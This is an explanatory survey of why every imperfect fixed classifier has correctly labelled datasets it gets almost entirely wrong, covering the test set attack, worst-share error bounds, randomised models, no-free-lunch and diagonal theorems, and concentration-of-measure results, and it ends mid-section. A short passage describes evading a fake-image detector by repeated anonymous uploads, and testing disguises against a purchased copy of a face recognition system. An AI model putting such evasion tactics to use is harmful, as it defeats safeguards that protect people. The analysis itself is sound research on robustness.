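# Worst-case datasets for a fixed classifier: why every imperfect model has inputs that it reliably gets wrong

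## What the claim says

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Programmers usually build one by collecting inputs whose labels people already know and running a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until most of its answers match those labels. According to Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, developers usually then freeze the parameters and run the same ones on new data indefinitely. A model in that state is a fixed classifier. It gives the same input the same label every time, unless somebody has built randomness into it.

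If a fixed classifier makes any mistakes, there is some collection of correctly labelled inputs on which it gets almost everything wrong, however good its average score. People use similar words for claims of quite different strength, and much of the disagreement goes away once they say which claim they mean.

Goodfellow gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs that each show one of ten things, such as an aeroplane, a cat or a ship. The collection reserves 10,000 pictures for testing. A classifier that mislabels 2% of those gets 200 wrong and 9,800 right, which is good enough for most purposes.

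### Error rate and error region

The 2% is an average over the data distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their true labels occur. In a distribution of labelled photographs, for example, tabby cats might appear often, cats in snow occasionally, and cats seen from directly below almost never. Standard theory assumes that all training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, or independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A test set is a finite batch of draws that developers keep out of training. The share of it that the model mislabels estimates the error rate, which is the share the model would get wrong over the whole distribution.

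Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, write the error rate as

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[h(x) \neq c(x)]$$

where *h* is the classifier, *c* gives each input its true label, and *D* is the distribution that the input *x* comes from. Two separate things go into this number. One is the set of inputs on which *h* and *c* disagree, the error region. The other is *D*, which only settles how often a draw lands in that region. As long as the model gets some inputs right and some wrong, a change of *D* can move the error rate anywhere between 0 and 100%, with the classifier and every true label exactly as they were.

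The 200 misclassified photographs are the part of the error region that 10,000 draws happened to hit. Nobody can list the rest by brute force. A picture depends on the object's angle, position and material, the lighting, and the distance to the camera. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2019) points out that no test set, however large, densely covers all the combinations.

In practice *D* does change after training, which is called distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. This is covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct label for any given picture does not. In label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple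 Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates label shift by drawing 80% positive and 20% negative film reviews, and it also counts adversarial inputs as a kind of distribution shift. It seems right to see a worst-case dataset the same way, as a distribution shift chosen by somebody with access to the model to cause as many errors as possible.

### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that, for a given imperfect classifier, some distribution of correctly labelled inputs yields near-total error. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) state in *Beyond Perturbations* that, given any classifier, a test distribution may concentrate on or near one of its errors. If the dataset may contain repeats, one confirmed error is enough to establish the claim, since the distribution can put all its weight there. If the items must all differ, one needs as many distinct errors as the dataset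 has items. This version does not specify what the failing inputs look like or whether anyone would encounter them.

A stronger version of the claim is that failing inputs lie close to ordinary ones, so that a limited change, or perturbation, to a picture the model handles well produces one it gets wrong. Evidence for this version has to include a measure of distance, a limit on it, and some reason to think that the change preserved the true label. That last item is easy to get wrong. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful perturbation in the literature. Under these definitions, the model's answer on the altered input *x′* must differ respectively from its answer on the original input *x*, from the true label of *x*, or from the true label of *x′*. Only the third definition guarantees that *x′* is in the error region. If someone alters a handwritten 3 until it is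 an 8, a classifier that changes its answer from "3" to "8" is right, but the alteration counts as a success under the first two definitions. The three definitions agree if the model was right about *x* and the change was too small to alter the true label, which experimenters usually assume for photographs.

Whether two inputs count as close depends on how distance is measured. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in the usual pixel-by-pixel measures. A result about nearby inputs under one measure may therefore fail under another. It also matters how many ordinary inputs have a misclassified neighbour, because a single cat image near the border with "dog" proves little. The usual statistic is robust accuracy, the share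 of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after the worst perturbation anyone found within the allowed distance. Goodfellow observes that this is not truly a worst-case measure, because the perturbation is the worst available but the starting image is drawn at random.

A more practical version of the claim, and the one that matters most to someone deploying a model, is that people can find failing inputs with reasonable effort and that the failures share a pattern. Finding an error easily is not enough to establish this. Someone who shows random test pictures to a model with a 2% error rate will find an error after about 50 pictures on average, but that error might be isolated. The practical version requires a systematic error, one that recurs when the same input is repeated and also occurs on other inputs that fit the same description.

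Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) define this formally in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They take a group of inputs that share something a person can name, measure the classifier's average loss on the group, and subtract the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because some of the inputs are ambiguous. A group with a large difference is a systematic error. If the ten-class model misses 70% of ships in fog and an ideal predictor would miss 5% of the same pictures, the other 65 points are due to the model. If the fog is so thick that an ideal predictor would also miss 70%, the difference is zero and no change to the model could reduce the errors. Among computer-generated pictures of minivans, Metzen and colleagues found a group that the network VGG16 labelled "snowplow" much more often than usual.

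Metzen and colleagues also fix the list of candidate groups before they look for failures. This helps because someone who sees the errors first can nearly always think up a description that fits them, and that description may not hold for the next hundred pictures. Evidence for the practical version therefore consists of a record of how much searching was needed, a description of the inputs the model gets wrong, and fresh inputs fitting that description on which the model fails again.

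Each of the stronger versions implies the existence version, but neither implies the other. Failing inputs may be very close to ordinary ones and still be hard to find. Failures may also follow a perfectly regular pattern, such as occurring on night photographs, and yet be far from every picture in the test set.

### The model comes first

In all three versions, somebody fixes the model first and then picks the dataset. The claim is that "for every imperfect classifier there is a dataset that defeats it", not that "there is a dataset that defeats every classifier". The second statement is false because the true labelling *c* is itself a classifier in the mathematical sense, and it scores 100% on any correctly labelled dataset. Once a dataset exists, a developer can also build a classifier that gets it right by storing its answers in a table and looking them up.

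Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a game between an attacker and a defender, and ask who goes first. If the attacker does, the defender has a large advantage, because any method of producing inputs that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If the defender goes first, one fixed model has to perform well on every distribution the attacker might then choose. Most research on defences assumes that the defender goes first, though Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers are vague about the order.

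Choosing the dataset after the model is fixed doesn't require an attacker, and can be part of an ordinary review. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, take the position of an outside reviewer of a medical model. The model is finished, and the reviewer has one i.i.d. test set and must find the subset of a given size on which the model does worst.

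In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the learner trains a classifier, an adversary who knows everything about it chooses the test inputs, and the learner then sees those inputs without their labels and may decline to classify some of them. A result about this setting is not a counterexample to the claim, which is about classifiers that must answer every time. The claim also doesn't depend on whether a dataset built against one model hurts a dozen others, though such a result would tell us something about how similar the models are.

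### Labels and permitted inputs

Two things must be fixed before anyone chooses a dataset, and the first is the true labels. If an adversary could relabel cats as "ships", they could drive any classifier to 100% error, even a perfect one, and the claim would be trivially true of every classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore keep the true labelling the same in training and testing. They think this is realistic for a filter that looks for illegal images, because whether an image is illegal depends only on the image. They add that if the law changes, the true labelling changes too.

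Establishing the correct labels takes work, because the labels that come with a test set are not always true. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then showed each flagged item to five human reviewers. For CIFAR-10, the algorithm flagged 275 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the reviewers rejected the given label on 54 of them, or 0.54% of the test set. Even if all 54 were among the 200 recorded misses in the running example, 146 misses would remain. The true number of bad labels may be higher, since the reviewers saw only what the algorithm had flagged, but it would have to be several times higher to account for all 200 misses. The margin is smaller on other datasets. In ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Northcutt and colleagues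 confirmed 2,916 wrong labels among the 50,000 validation images, or nearly 6%.

A majority of reviewers agreed on a different label for only 18 of those 54 pictures, and they reached no majority on 32. No one can establish a true label for a picture like that, so a worst-case dataset should leave it out.

The second thing to settle is which inputs the adversary may use. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five rules, which run roughly from strict to loose:

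- The adversary receives a random draw from the data distribution and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- The adversary receives a random draw and may change it visibly, provided the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- The adversary may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- The adversary may submit anything with the required content. Any cat will do, from any source.
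- The adversary may submit anything at all.

The last rule is a problem for a ten-class model because coloured static has no true label among the ten, so it is unclear what would count as an error. A sensible choice for the running example is any real photograph, shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, in which people agree that exactly one of the ten objects appears. This includes night scenes and strange angles but excludes static.

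Correct labels do not by themselves make a dataset worth worrying about. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there was one. The fact that a doctor ordered the test is already a hint of illness. With no limit on how testing habits may change, the worst case for the model is a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. Every label in that dataset is true, and no such hospital exists. Thams and colleagues therefore define the worst case as the highest expected loss over a stated set of plausible distributions,

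$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where *f* is the fixed model, *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the set $\mathcal{P}$ carries all the judgement about what could really happen. Subbaswamy and colleagues make that judgement variable by variable. Their user can let the habits of doctors vary while the mix of patients stays as it was. They also warn that one dataset supports only so much: records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would do in intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department.

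The claim applies only to a model that errs on at least one permitted input. Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would have an error rate well above 1 in 10,000, though he knows of no good way to estimate the figure for CIFAR-10. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the unavoidable errors come from ambiguous inputs, which the rules above exclude. Some classifiers may make no errors on the inputs that remain. For example, a program that sorts strings of eight binary digits by whether they contain an odd number of ones has only 256 possible inputs. A person can check them all in an afternoon, and if every answer is right, the program has no worst-case dataset.

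## Existence arguments that need no geometry

A classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs are enough to build a worst-case dataset. The crudest method is the test set attack, which Gilmer and colleagues described. The attacker submits unaltered inputs from the data distribution and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds a second step, in which the attacker submits the first failing input repeatedly. The attacker has to know the true labels and see the model's answers, but does not need the parameters or a definition of which inputs are close to each other.

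Gilmer and colleagues meant the attack as a check on published claims to have secured classifiers against small perturbations. Every defence they surveyed left some errors on the ordinary test set, so all of them were vulnerable to the attack. Many had also raised the ordinary error rate, which made those models easier to attack in this way than undefended models.

The first step, finding an input that the classifier gets wrong, takes no skill. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for posts about Not Hotdog, an app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog and is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. They found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

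### Repeating one mistake

Suppose the attacker may submit *m* inputs to a deterministic model with error rate *r*. Each fresh draw is wrong with probability *r*, so the attacker needs 1/*r* draws on average to find a mistake. From then on every submission is the same input and every answer is wrong. About *m* − 1/*r* of the *m* answers are therefore wrong, and Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as

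$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - \frac{1}{r}}{m}$$

For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and 10,000 submissions, the search takes 50 pictures on average and the remaining 9,950 answers are wrong, which is 99.5%. (Goodfellow prints 99.51%, because the fiftieth picture is itself a mistake.)

Better accuracy does little to help. If the developer halves the error rate to 1%, the attacker needs another 50 pictures and still gets 99%. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing the error rate on natural data, or the total volume of inputs that the model gets wrong. Goodfellow, who co-wrote their paper, disagrees. He replies that for any *r* above zero, an attacker with enough time can push the error rate as close to 100% as they like by increasing *m*.

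Goodfellow also works out how accurate a model would have to be to keep the attack down to 5% over 10,000 submissions. The formula then requires 1/*r* to be 9,500, which makes *r* roughly 0.0001. This figure is too lenient, because the formula treats the search as if it always took exactly its average length. That does no harm when the search is short compared with *m*, but here the two are nearly equal. The exact calculation is not much harder. The attacker has found a mistake by the *t*-th submission with probability $1-(1-r)^t$, and this is also the chance that the *t*-th answer is wrong. Averaging over all *m* submissions gives

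$$1 - \frac{(1-r)\left(1-(1-r)^m\right)}{rm}$$

At *r* = 0.02 the result is again 99.5%. At *r* = 0.0001 it is about 37%, since the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake and will sometimes find it early. Limiting the result to 5% requires an *r* of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 pictures.

The attacker should also check the failing picture's label before repeating the picture. Of the 200 recorded misses in the CIFAR-10 example, up to 54 could be pictures whose given label the human reviewers rejected, and the model may have been right on some of those. Skipping all 54 would increase the average search only from 50 pictures to about 68.

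An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "ship" for a cat, has a harder task. Goodfellow roughly accounts for this by dividing *r* by the number of classes. With ten classes, the search then takes about 500 pictures and the error rate under attack is 95%. A speech recogniser that outputs whole sentences has so many possible outputs that ordinary inputs almost never produce the one the attacker wants, so the attack mostly fails.

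Whether anyone can carry out the attack in practice depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Goodfellow compares a detector of faked images with a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. Someone who wants to spread a fake can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and circulate one that got through. A detector with 99% accuracy on random images is not much protection, since a single success is enough. At the guarded entrance, someone who turns up repeatedly in different patterned glasses is likely to be arrested. But if the face recognition system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test the glasses on it at home. An attacker with a copy of the model can also finish the search before the real attack, and so get 100% error from the first submission.

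### Forbidding repeats

One photograph repeated 9,950 times is a dataset only in a technical sense. We can instead require distinct items and ask how badly the model can do on a subset of its own test set.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) answer this exactly in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, where CVaR (conditional value at risk) here means the average loss over the worst-off share *a* of the items. Suppose a test set has *n* items, each with one true label, and a deterministic model with average error *R* gets *Rn* of them wrong. An adversary spreads a total weight of 1 over the items, with at most 1/(*an*) on any one of them. If *an* is a whole number, the adversary can do no better than to pick *an* items and weight them equally.

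A deterministic model is either right or wrong on each item, so the adversary puts as much weight as possible on the wrong ones. They can hold at most *Rn* × 1/(*an*) = *R*/*a* between them. If this is 1 or more, the adversary can put all the weight on errors. If it is less, the leftover weight has to go on items that the model gets right. The error rate on the worst share *a* is therefore

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{a}\right)$$

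For the classifier with 200 errors among 10,000 pictures, this gives:

| Share of the test set | Pictures chosen | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

So a model can still get every input wrong in a dataset without repeats, but that dataset can be no larger than the share of the data that the model already gets wrong.

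A reviewer who wants a larger dataset of distinct failures can collect new pictures, run the model on them, and keep only those it gets wrong, so that the model scores zero on the resulting dataset. At a 2% error rate, this takes an average of 50 pictures with correct labels per failure, so 10,000 distinct failures need about 500,000 pictures. The method works as long as the distribution keeps supplying new inputs, as it does for photographs. It wouldn't work for strings of eight binary digits, because there are only 256 of them.

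The identity contains very little information about the model, though. The right-hand side depends only on *R* and *a*, so any two deterministic models with 98% accuracy have the same error rate on their worst 10%. One might fail only on ships in fog, and the other on 200 pictures with nothing in common except that the model got them wrong. Nobody can use that description to predict which new pictures it will get wrong.

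Zhai and colleagues conclude that training a deterministic model for its worst 10%, or any other share, cannot beat training for the average when success is measured by counting mistakes. The worst-share error never falls when the average error rises, so a model with the lowest possible average error also has the lowest possible error on its worst share. Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama had earlier reached the same conclusion for a broad family of worst-case measures. Zhai and colleagues note that some researchers avoid this result by assuming more about which subpopulations can occur, for example that the members of each group share an attribute.

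The identity also limits how high any group's error rate can be. If a model has a 2% error rate, a group that makes up 10% of the data can have an error rate of at most 20%, however the group is defined, and a group that makes up half of the data can have at most 4%. A group that makes up 2% or less can have an error rate of 100%. Zhai and colleagues call the bound loose, since the worst real group will usually have a much lower error rate than the worst possible selection of the same size.

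### Fixed randomness

Both arguments so far assume that the model always gives the same answer for the same input. A developer could instead build in randomness with fixed probabilities, so that the model labels a given picture "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues show that choosing among models at random can reduce the error on the worst subpopulation. In their example, five deterministic models each have 90% accuracy, and no two are wrong on the same item, so their errors together cover half of the test set. Each model alone has a 100% error rate on its worst 10% of items. If the developer instead picks one of the five at random for each query, the combined model is wrong with probability 1/5 on the half that the errors cover and always right on the other half. Its average error is still 10%, but its error on the worst 10% falls to 20%.

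They also prove that a randomised model never does worse against this adversary than a deterministic one with the same average error. The adversary can put a weight of at most 1/(*an*) on each item. If the model is wrong on item *i* with probability $p_i$, the weighted error is therefore at most the sum of all the $p_i$ divided by *an*, which is *R*/*a* again. A deterministic model reaches that limit (or 100%, if that is lower), because each $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and the adversary can put as much weight as allowed on the items where it is 1. A randomised model can spread the same total error over many items, with a small chance of error on each, so that the adversary has no items with concentrated error to choose.

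The example overstates the benefit of randomness. If at least four of the five models are right on every item, a majority vote among them is a perfect deterministic classifier, so the developer had no need to randomize. Real models' errors overlap, however. Zhai and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and combined them at random with carefully chosen weights. On small worst-case shares of the data, the combination had a much lower error rate than a single network, but its average error was no lower. They observe that methods like theirs improve the worst cases by giving up some accuracy on most of the data.

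Repeated attempts are a further problem for randomised models. Zhai and colleagues mention a person who applies for a credit card again and again until the model approves it. If the model wrongly approves that application 20% of the time, the person needs five attempts on average. The error rate stays at 20%, but the applicant may need only one approval.

Goodfellow's argument concerns the error rate of a randomised model. An attacker who finds one mistake cannot just repeat it, because it may have been a fluke. The attacker submits each candidate input several times, estimates how often the model gets it wrong, and settles on the worst one found. At some point they must decide whether to keep exploiting an input that the model gets wrong 60% of the time or look for one it gets wrong more often. This is slower than the plain test set attack, but the attacker can still achieve an error rate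 above 50% if there is an input whose most likely label is wrong. The true label of that input is less likely than some other label, so its probability must be below 50%.

A randomised model can keep its error rate below 50% on every permitted input only if its most likely label is right on all of them. Always choosing that label would then eliminate its errors. Zhai and colleagues' five models meet this condition, which is why the error on their worst items could be as low as 20%. If a model's most likely label is wrong on any permitted input, fixed randomness can at best reduce its worst-case error from 100% to a little over 50%. Goodfellow adds that allowing the model to decline some inputs doesn't change the analysis much, provided it still gives some wrong answers. He concludes that a secure model would have to change during use.

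### Theorems in which the labels vary

Two families of theorems are correct but less relevant than they seem to the claim that every classifier must fail somewhere, although people often cite them as proof.

The first consists of the no-free-lunch theorems. A standard version comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the proof in a form that a computer can check. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. Let *A* be any learning algorithm, and let the number of training examples *m* be less than half the number of inputs in *X*. Then there is a distribution *D* over labelled inputs for which both of the following hold:

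- Some classifier *f* has an error rate of zero on *D*, or $L_D(f) = 0$.
- When *A* trains on a sample *S* of *m* draws from *D*, the resulting classifier has an error rate above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, or

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\left[L_D(A(S)) > \tfrac{1}{8}\right] \geq \tfrac{1}{7}$$

Sutherland (2024), in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, gives a short proof of a closely related version. He takes 2*m* equally likely inputs and labels each one by tossing a coin. The algorithm sees at most *m* of them in training, so at least half remain unseen. The training data contains no information about the labels of unseen inputs, so the classifier gets them wrong half the time. Its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and *D* uses that labelling.

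The 1/7 comes from converting an average into a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the error rate is above 1/8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the average is at most *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/8. For the average to reach 1/4, *p* has to be at least 1/7.

The theorem applies to a learning algorithm before training, and the bad distribution depends on both the algorithm and the size of the training set. Sutherland points out that a larger training set may require a different bad distribution, so there may be no single distribution on which the algorithm keeps failing as the training set grows. Sutherland also proves a lower bound on error that shrinks with more data. It uses the VC dimension *d* of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a training set of *m* examples, where *m* > *d*/2, some distribution gives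 an error rate above (*d* − 1)/(32*m*) with a probability of more than 1%. With *d* = 1,001 and *m* = 100,000, the bound is about 0.03%.

The proof works by choosing the labels. For example, a correct odd-or-even program is right about all 256 strings of eight binary digits. By the theorem, for every algorithm that trains on 127 or fewer of those strings, there is some labelling of the strings that it learns badly. That labelling need not have anything to do with odd and even, and the program remains right about every string. The theorem is less trivial than relabelling the inputs of a finished model only because the labelling must be fixed before the training examples are drawn.

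In a related result, Wolpert showed that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling. Sutherland thinks people get "a little mystical" about such results. Real-world labels are not random, and experience shows that some families of classifiers predict them better than others. Sutherland also discusses a theorem about the computing time that learning takes, and gives an example of a task that any sensible algorithm can still learn, in which the correct response to every input is "banana please".

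### Diagonal arguments

The second family is more recent and mostly concerns language models. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapt the argument by which the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a list $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and the possible inputs in another list $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and write every model's answer to every input in a table. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's answer on the second input, and so on down the diagonal. With yes-or-no questions and three models, the table might look like this:

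| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | **yes** | no | no |
| $h_1$ | yes | **yes** | no |
| $h_2$ | no | no | **no** |
| Stipulated truth | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues first prove that, for any set of models that a computer can list, every model in every state is wrong on at least one input. They then extend the result to errors on infinitely many inputs, and finally to all computable language models. One way to get infinitely many errors is to set the correct answer on each input to differ from one model's output, returning to each model infinitely often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every language model wrong on infinitely many inputs, regardless of its architecture, training algorithm or training data.

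The difficulty is in the bottom row of the table. If $s_0$ is "Is Paris the capital of France?" and the first model answers "yes", the construction makes "no" the correct answer. The other papers in this family do the same. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) allows questions to have many correct answers, and it defines the correct answers to the chosen question as everything except the model's most likely answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explicitly acknowledges that the proof needs a truth function defined outside the set of models.

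That function is itself computable when a computer can list the models, so some program that is not on the list gets every input right even under the stipulated truth. The argument also does not show that a model must make errors on a task whose labels are already settled. For example, a short program can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones. It stays correct when it is listed in Cantor's table, where the diagonal labelling simply differs from the correct odd/even labels on at least one string.

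A model can fail on infinitely many inputs whose total probability is tiny. For example, a model that fails only on inputs of more than a million characters has infinitely many errors, but its users might never see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* makes this point in its title.

Goldwasser and colleagues require the true labelling to be fixed, so neither family of theorems counts as evidence about a given model. The theorems do show that no learning algorithm succeeds whatever the labels turn out to be, and that no list of models contains a perfect one for every conceivable true labelling. But a classifier doesn't need such an algorithm or list to sort ten kinds of object correctly.

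The test set attack and the min(1, *R*/*a*) identity keep the labels fixed, and they establish the existence version of the claim for any deterministic model with at least one permitted error. They don't help with the version about nearby inputs, since neither involves a distance. They partly support the practical version, because a repeatable failure is easy to find. Only further testing can show whether the model also fails on other pictures of the same kind.

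### A model with no errors

The existence version has one exception, a model that is right on every permitted input. The test set attack fails at its first step against such a model. Such a model has *R* = 0, so its error on the worst share is zero for every *a*. An attacker who keeps trying a randomised model of this kind will never find an error.

An error rate of zero is a slightly weaker condition than having no errors, because inputs that the data distribution never produces don't affect the rate. Goodfellow makes a similar point in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, in a passage that gives his own view. He notes that a simple formula for altering pictures fools most undefended models with very high probability, even though the altered pictures take up no volume in the input space. If the rules permit such pictures, a model could have an error rate of zero on natural data and still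 have a worst-case dataset.

The exception therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, and these must be specified in advance. Suppose a program stores the right answer for each of the 256 eight-digit binary strings and replies "even" to anything else. It has no worst-case dataset among the eight-digit strings. If nine-digit strings are also permitted, it gets all 256 of those with an odd number of ones wrong. When a domain is too large to list, only a proof of correctness can establish that the exception applies.

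## Theorems that place failing inputs close to ordinary ones

Several theorems published in 2018 show that a classifier's failures can lie close to ordinary inputs. They rely on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any region with a small but fixed probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier's errors form such a region, almost every ordinary input has a misclassified neighbour. Replacing each test input with its nearest failure would then produce a worst-case dataset whose items nearly all differ from one another and resemble ordinary inputs.

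Nobody disputes the geometry. The disagreement is about whether photographs and other real inputs are distributed in the way that the theorems assume.

### The Gaussian case

Concentration is easiest to see in the standard Gaussian distribution, where an input is a list of *n* numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *n* be 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Real pictures do not follow this distribution, but it allows an exact calculation.

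Suppose a classifier is wrong on every point whose first number is below −2.33 and right on all others. A draw from the bell curve falls below −2.33 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is about 1%. The shortest way into the error region is to lower the first number and leave the other 3,071 unchanged, so the points within distance *t* of the region are those whose first number is below −2.33 + *t*. Their probability is Φ(−2.33 + *t*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below *z*. This probability is 50% at *t* = 2.33 and 99% at *t* = 4.65.

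A distance of 4.65 is short here, about 8% of the length of a typical point. A point's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and each square averages 1, so a typical length is about √3072, or 55. Two random points are typically about 78 apart. A shift of 4.65 can still take a point across almost the whole range of one coordinate, because one coordinate contributes very little to the length.

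A developer might hope that errors arranged in some other shape would be further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, rules this out. In the form that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) give in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, it states that for any region *E* with probability γ(*E*), the set $E_t$ of points within distance *t* of it satisfies

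$$\gamma(E_t) \geq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma(E)) + t\right)$$

The two sides are equal when *E* is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The error region above is a half-space, so it is the best case for the developer. Any other region with a probability of 1% is within a distance of 4.65 of at least 99% of points.

Reducing the error rate increases these distances only slowly:

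| Error rate | Distance that reaches 50% of points | Distance that reaches 99% of points | The latter as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 8.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 | 10.9% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.08 | 12.8% |

The number of dimensions matters only because it determines the typical length of a point; it does not appear in the inequality. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a Gaussian point with that many coordinates has a length of about 388. A shift of 4.65 is 1.2% of that length. In one dimension, the same shift would be several times the length of a typical point.

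### Theorems about the error region

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier has to decide which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then found errors by searching along the surface of each sphere, so that every candidate kept its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found an error 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

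Their theorem says how far away errors can be. If a model has accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, where *p* is at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is essentially the Gaussian calculation, rescaled to a sphere of radius 1. In 500 dimensions, it gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million.

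Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three quite different designs on training sets of five sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. For this task, then, bad network design does not explain the nearby failures, and a developer can move them farther away only by lowering the network's error rate.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors on the spheres, and a classifier can make none. A program that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 is always right, and no shift shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a more general method that also produces a near-perfect classifier for the spheres, even under attack.

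Random testing may not reveal whether such a region exists. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its inputs, so that its decision boundary is a stretched sphere with 500 coefficients, one for each direction. The network makes no errors if and only if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, all the coefficients fell in that range. With a million training points, more than half the coefficients fell outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical point. When they continued training a network that had started with no errors, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

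In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed that if a classifier has a non-negligible error rate on a concentrated space, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one. They call a space concentrated if almost every point lies close to any given region with probability at least one half. An error region is usually much smaller than that, so they use the property twice, first to show that the points near the error region have a total probability of at least one half, and then to show that almost every other point lies close to those.

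Suppose the error region has a probability of 1%, and let *b* be a distance such that, for any region with a probability of at least one half, fewer than 1% of points lie further than *b* from it. Then at least half of all points lie within *b* of an error. Otherwise, the points further than *b* from every error would have a probability of more than one half, so fewer than 1% of points would lie further than *b* from them. These points would include every error, which contradicts the error region's probability of 1%. Because the points within *b* of an error have a probability of at least one half, more than 99% of all points lie within *b* of them, and so within 2*b* of an error. In the Gaussian case *b* is about 2.33, so 2*b* is again about 4.65.

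The theorem covers a large class of spaces called Lévy families, which includes spheres, cubes, shuffled lists and strings of independent symbols. The distance between two strings is the number of symbols that differ, and changing on the order of √*n* symbols is enough to move most strings of length *n* into the error region. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random binary digits and a classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with more than about 5,116 ones. Changing at most about 230 digits (2.3%) then moves 99% of strings into the error region.

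Both theorems concern real errors, since the classifier has to be wrong about the altered input's own true label.

### Theorems that need only a split into classes

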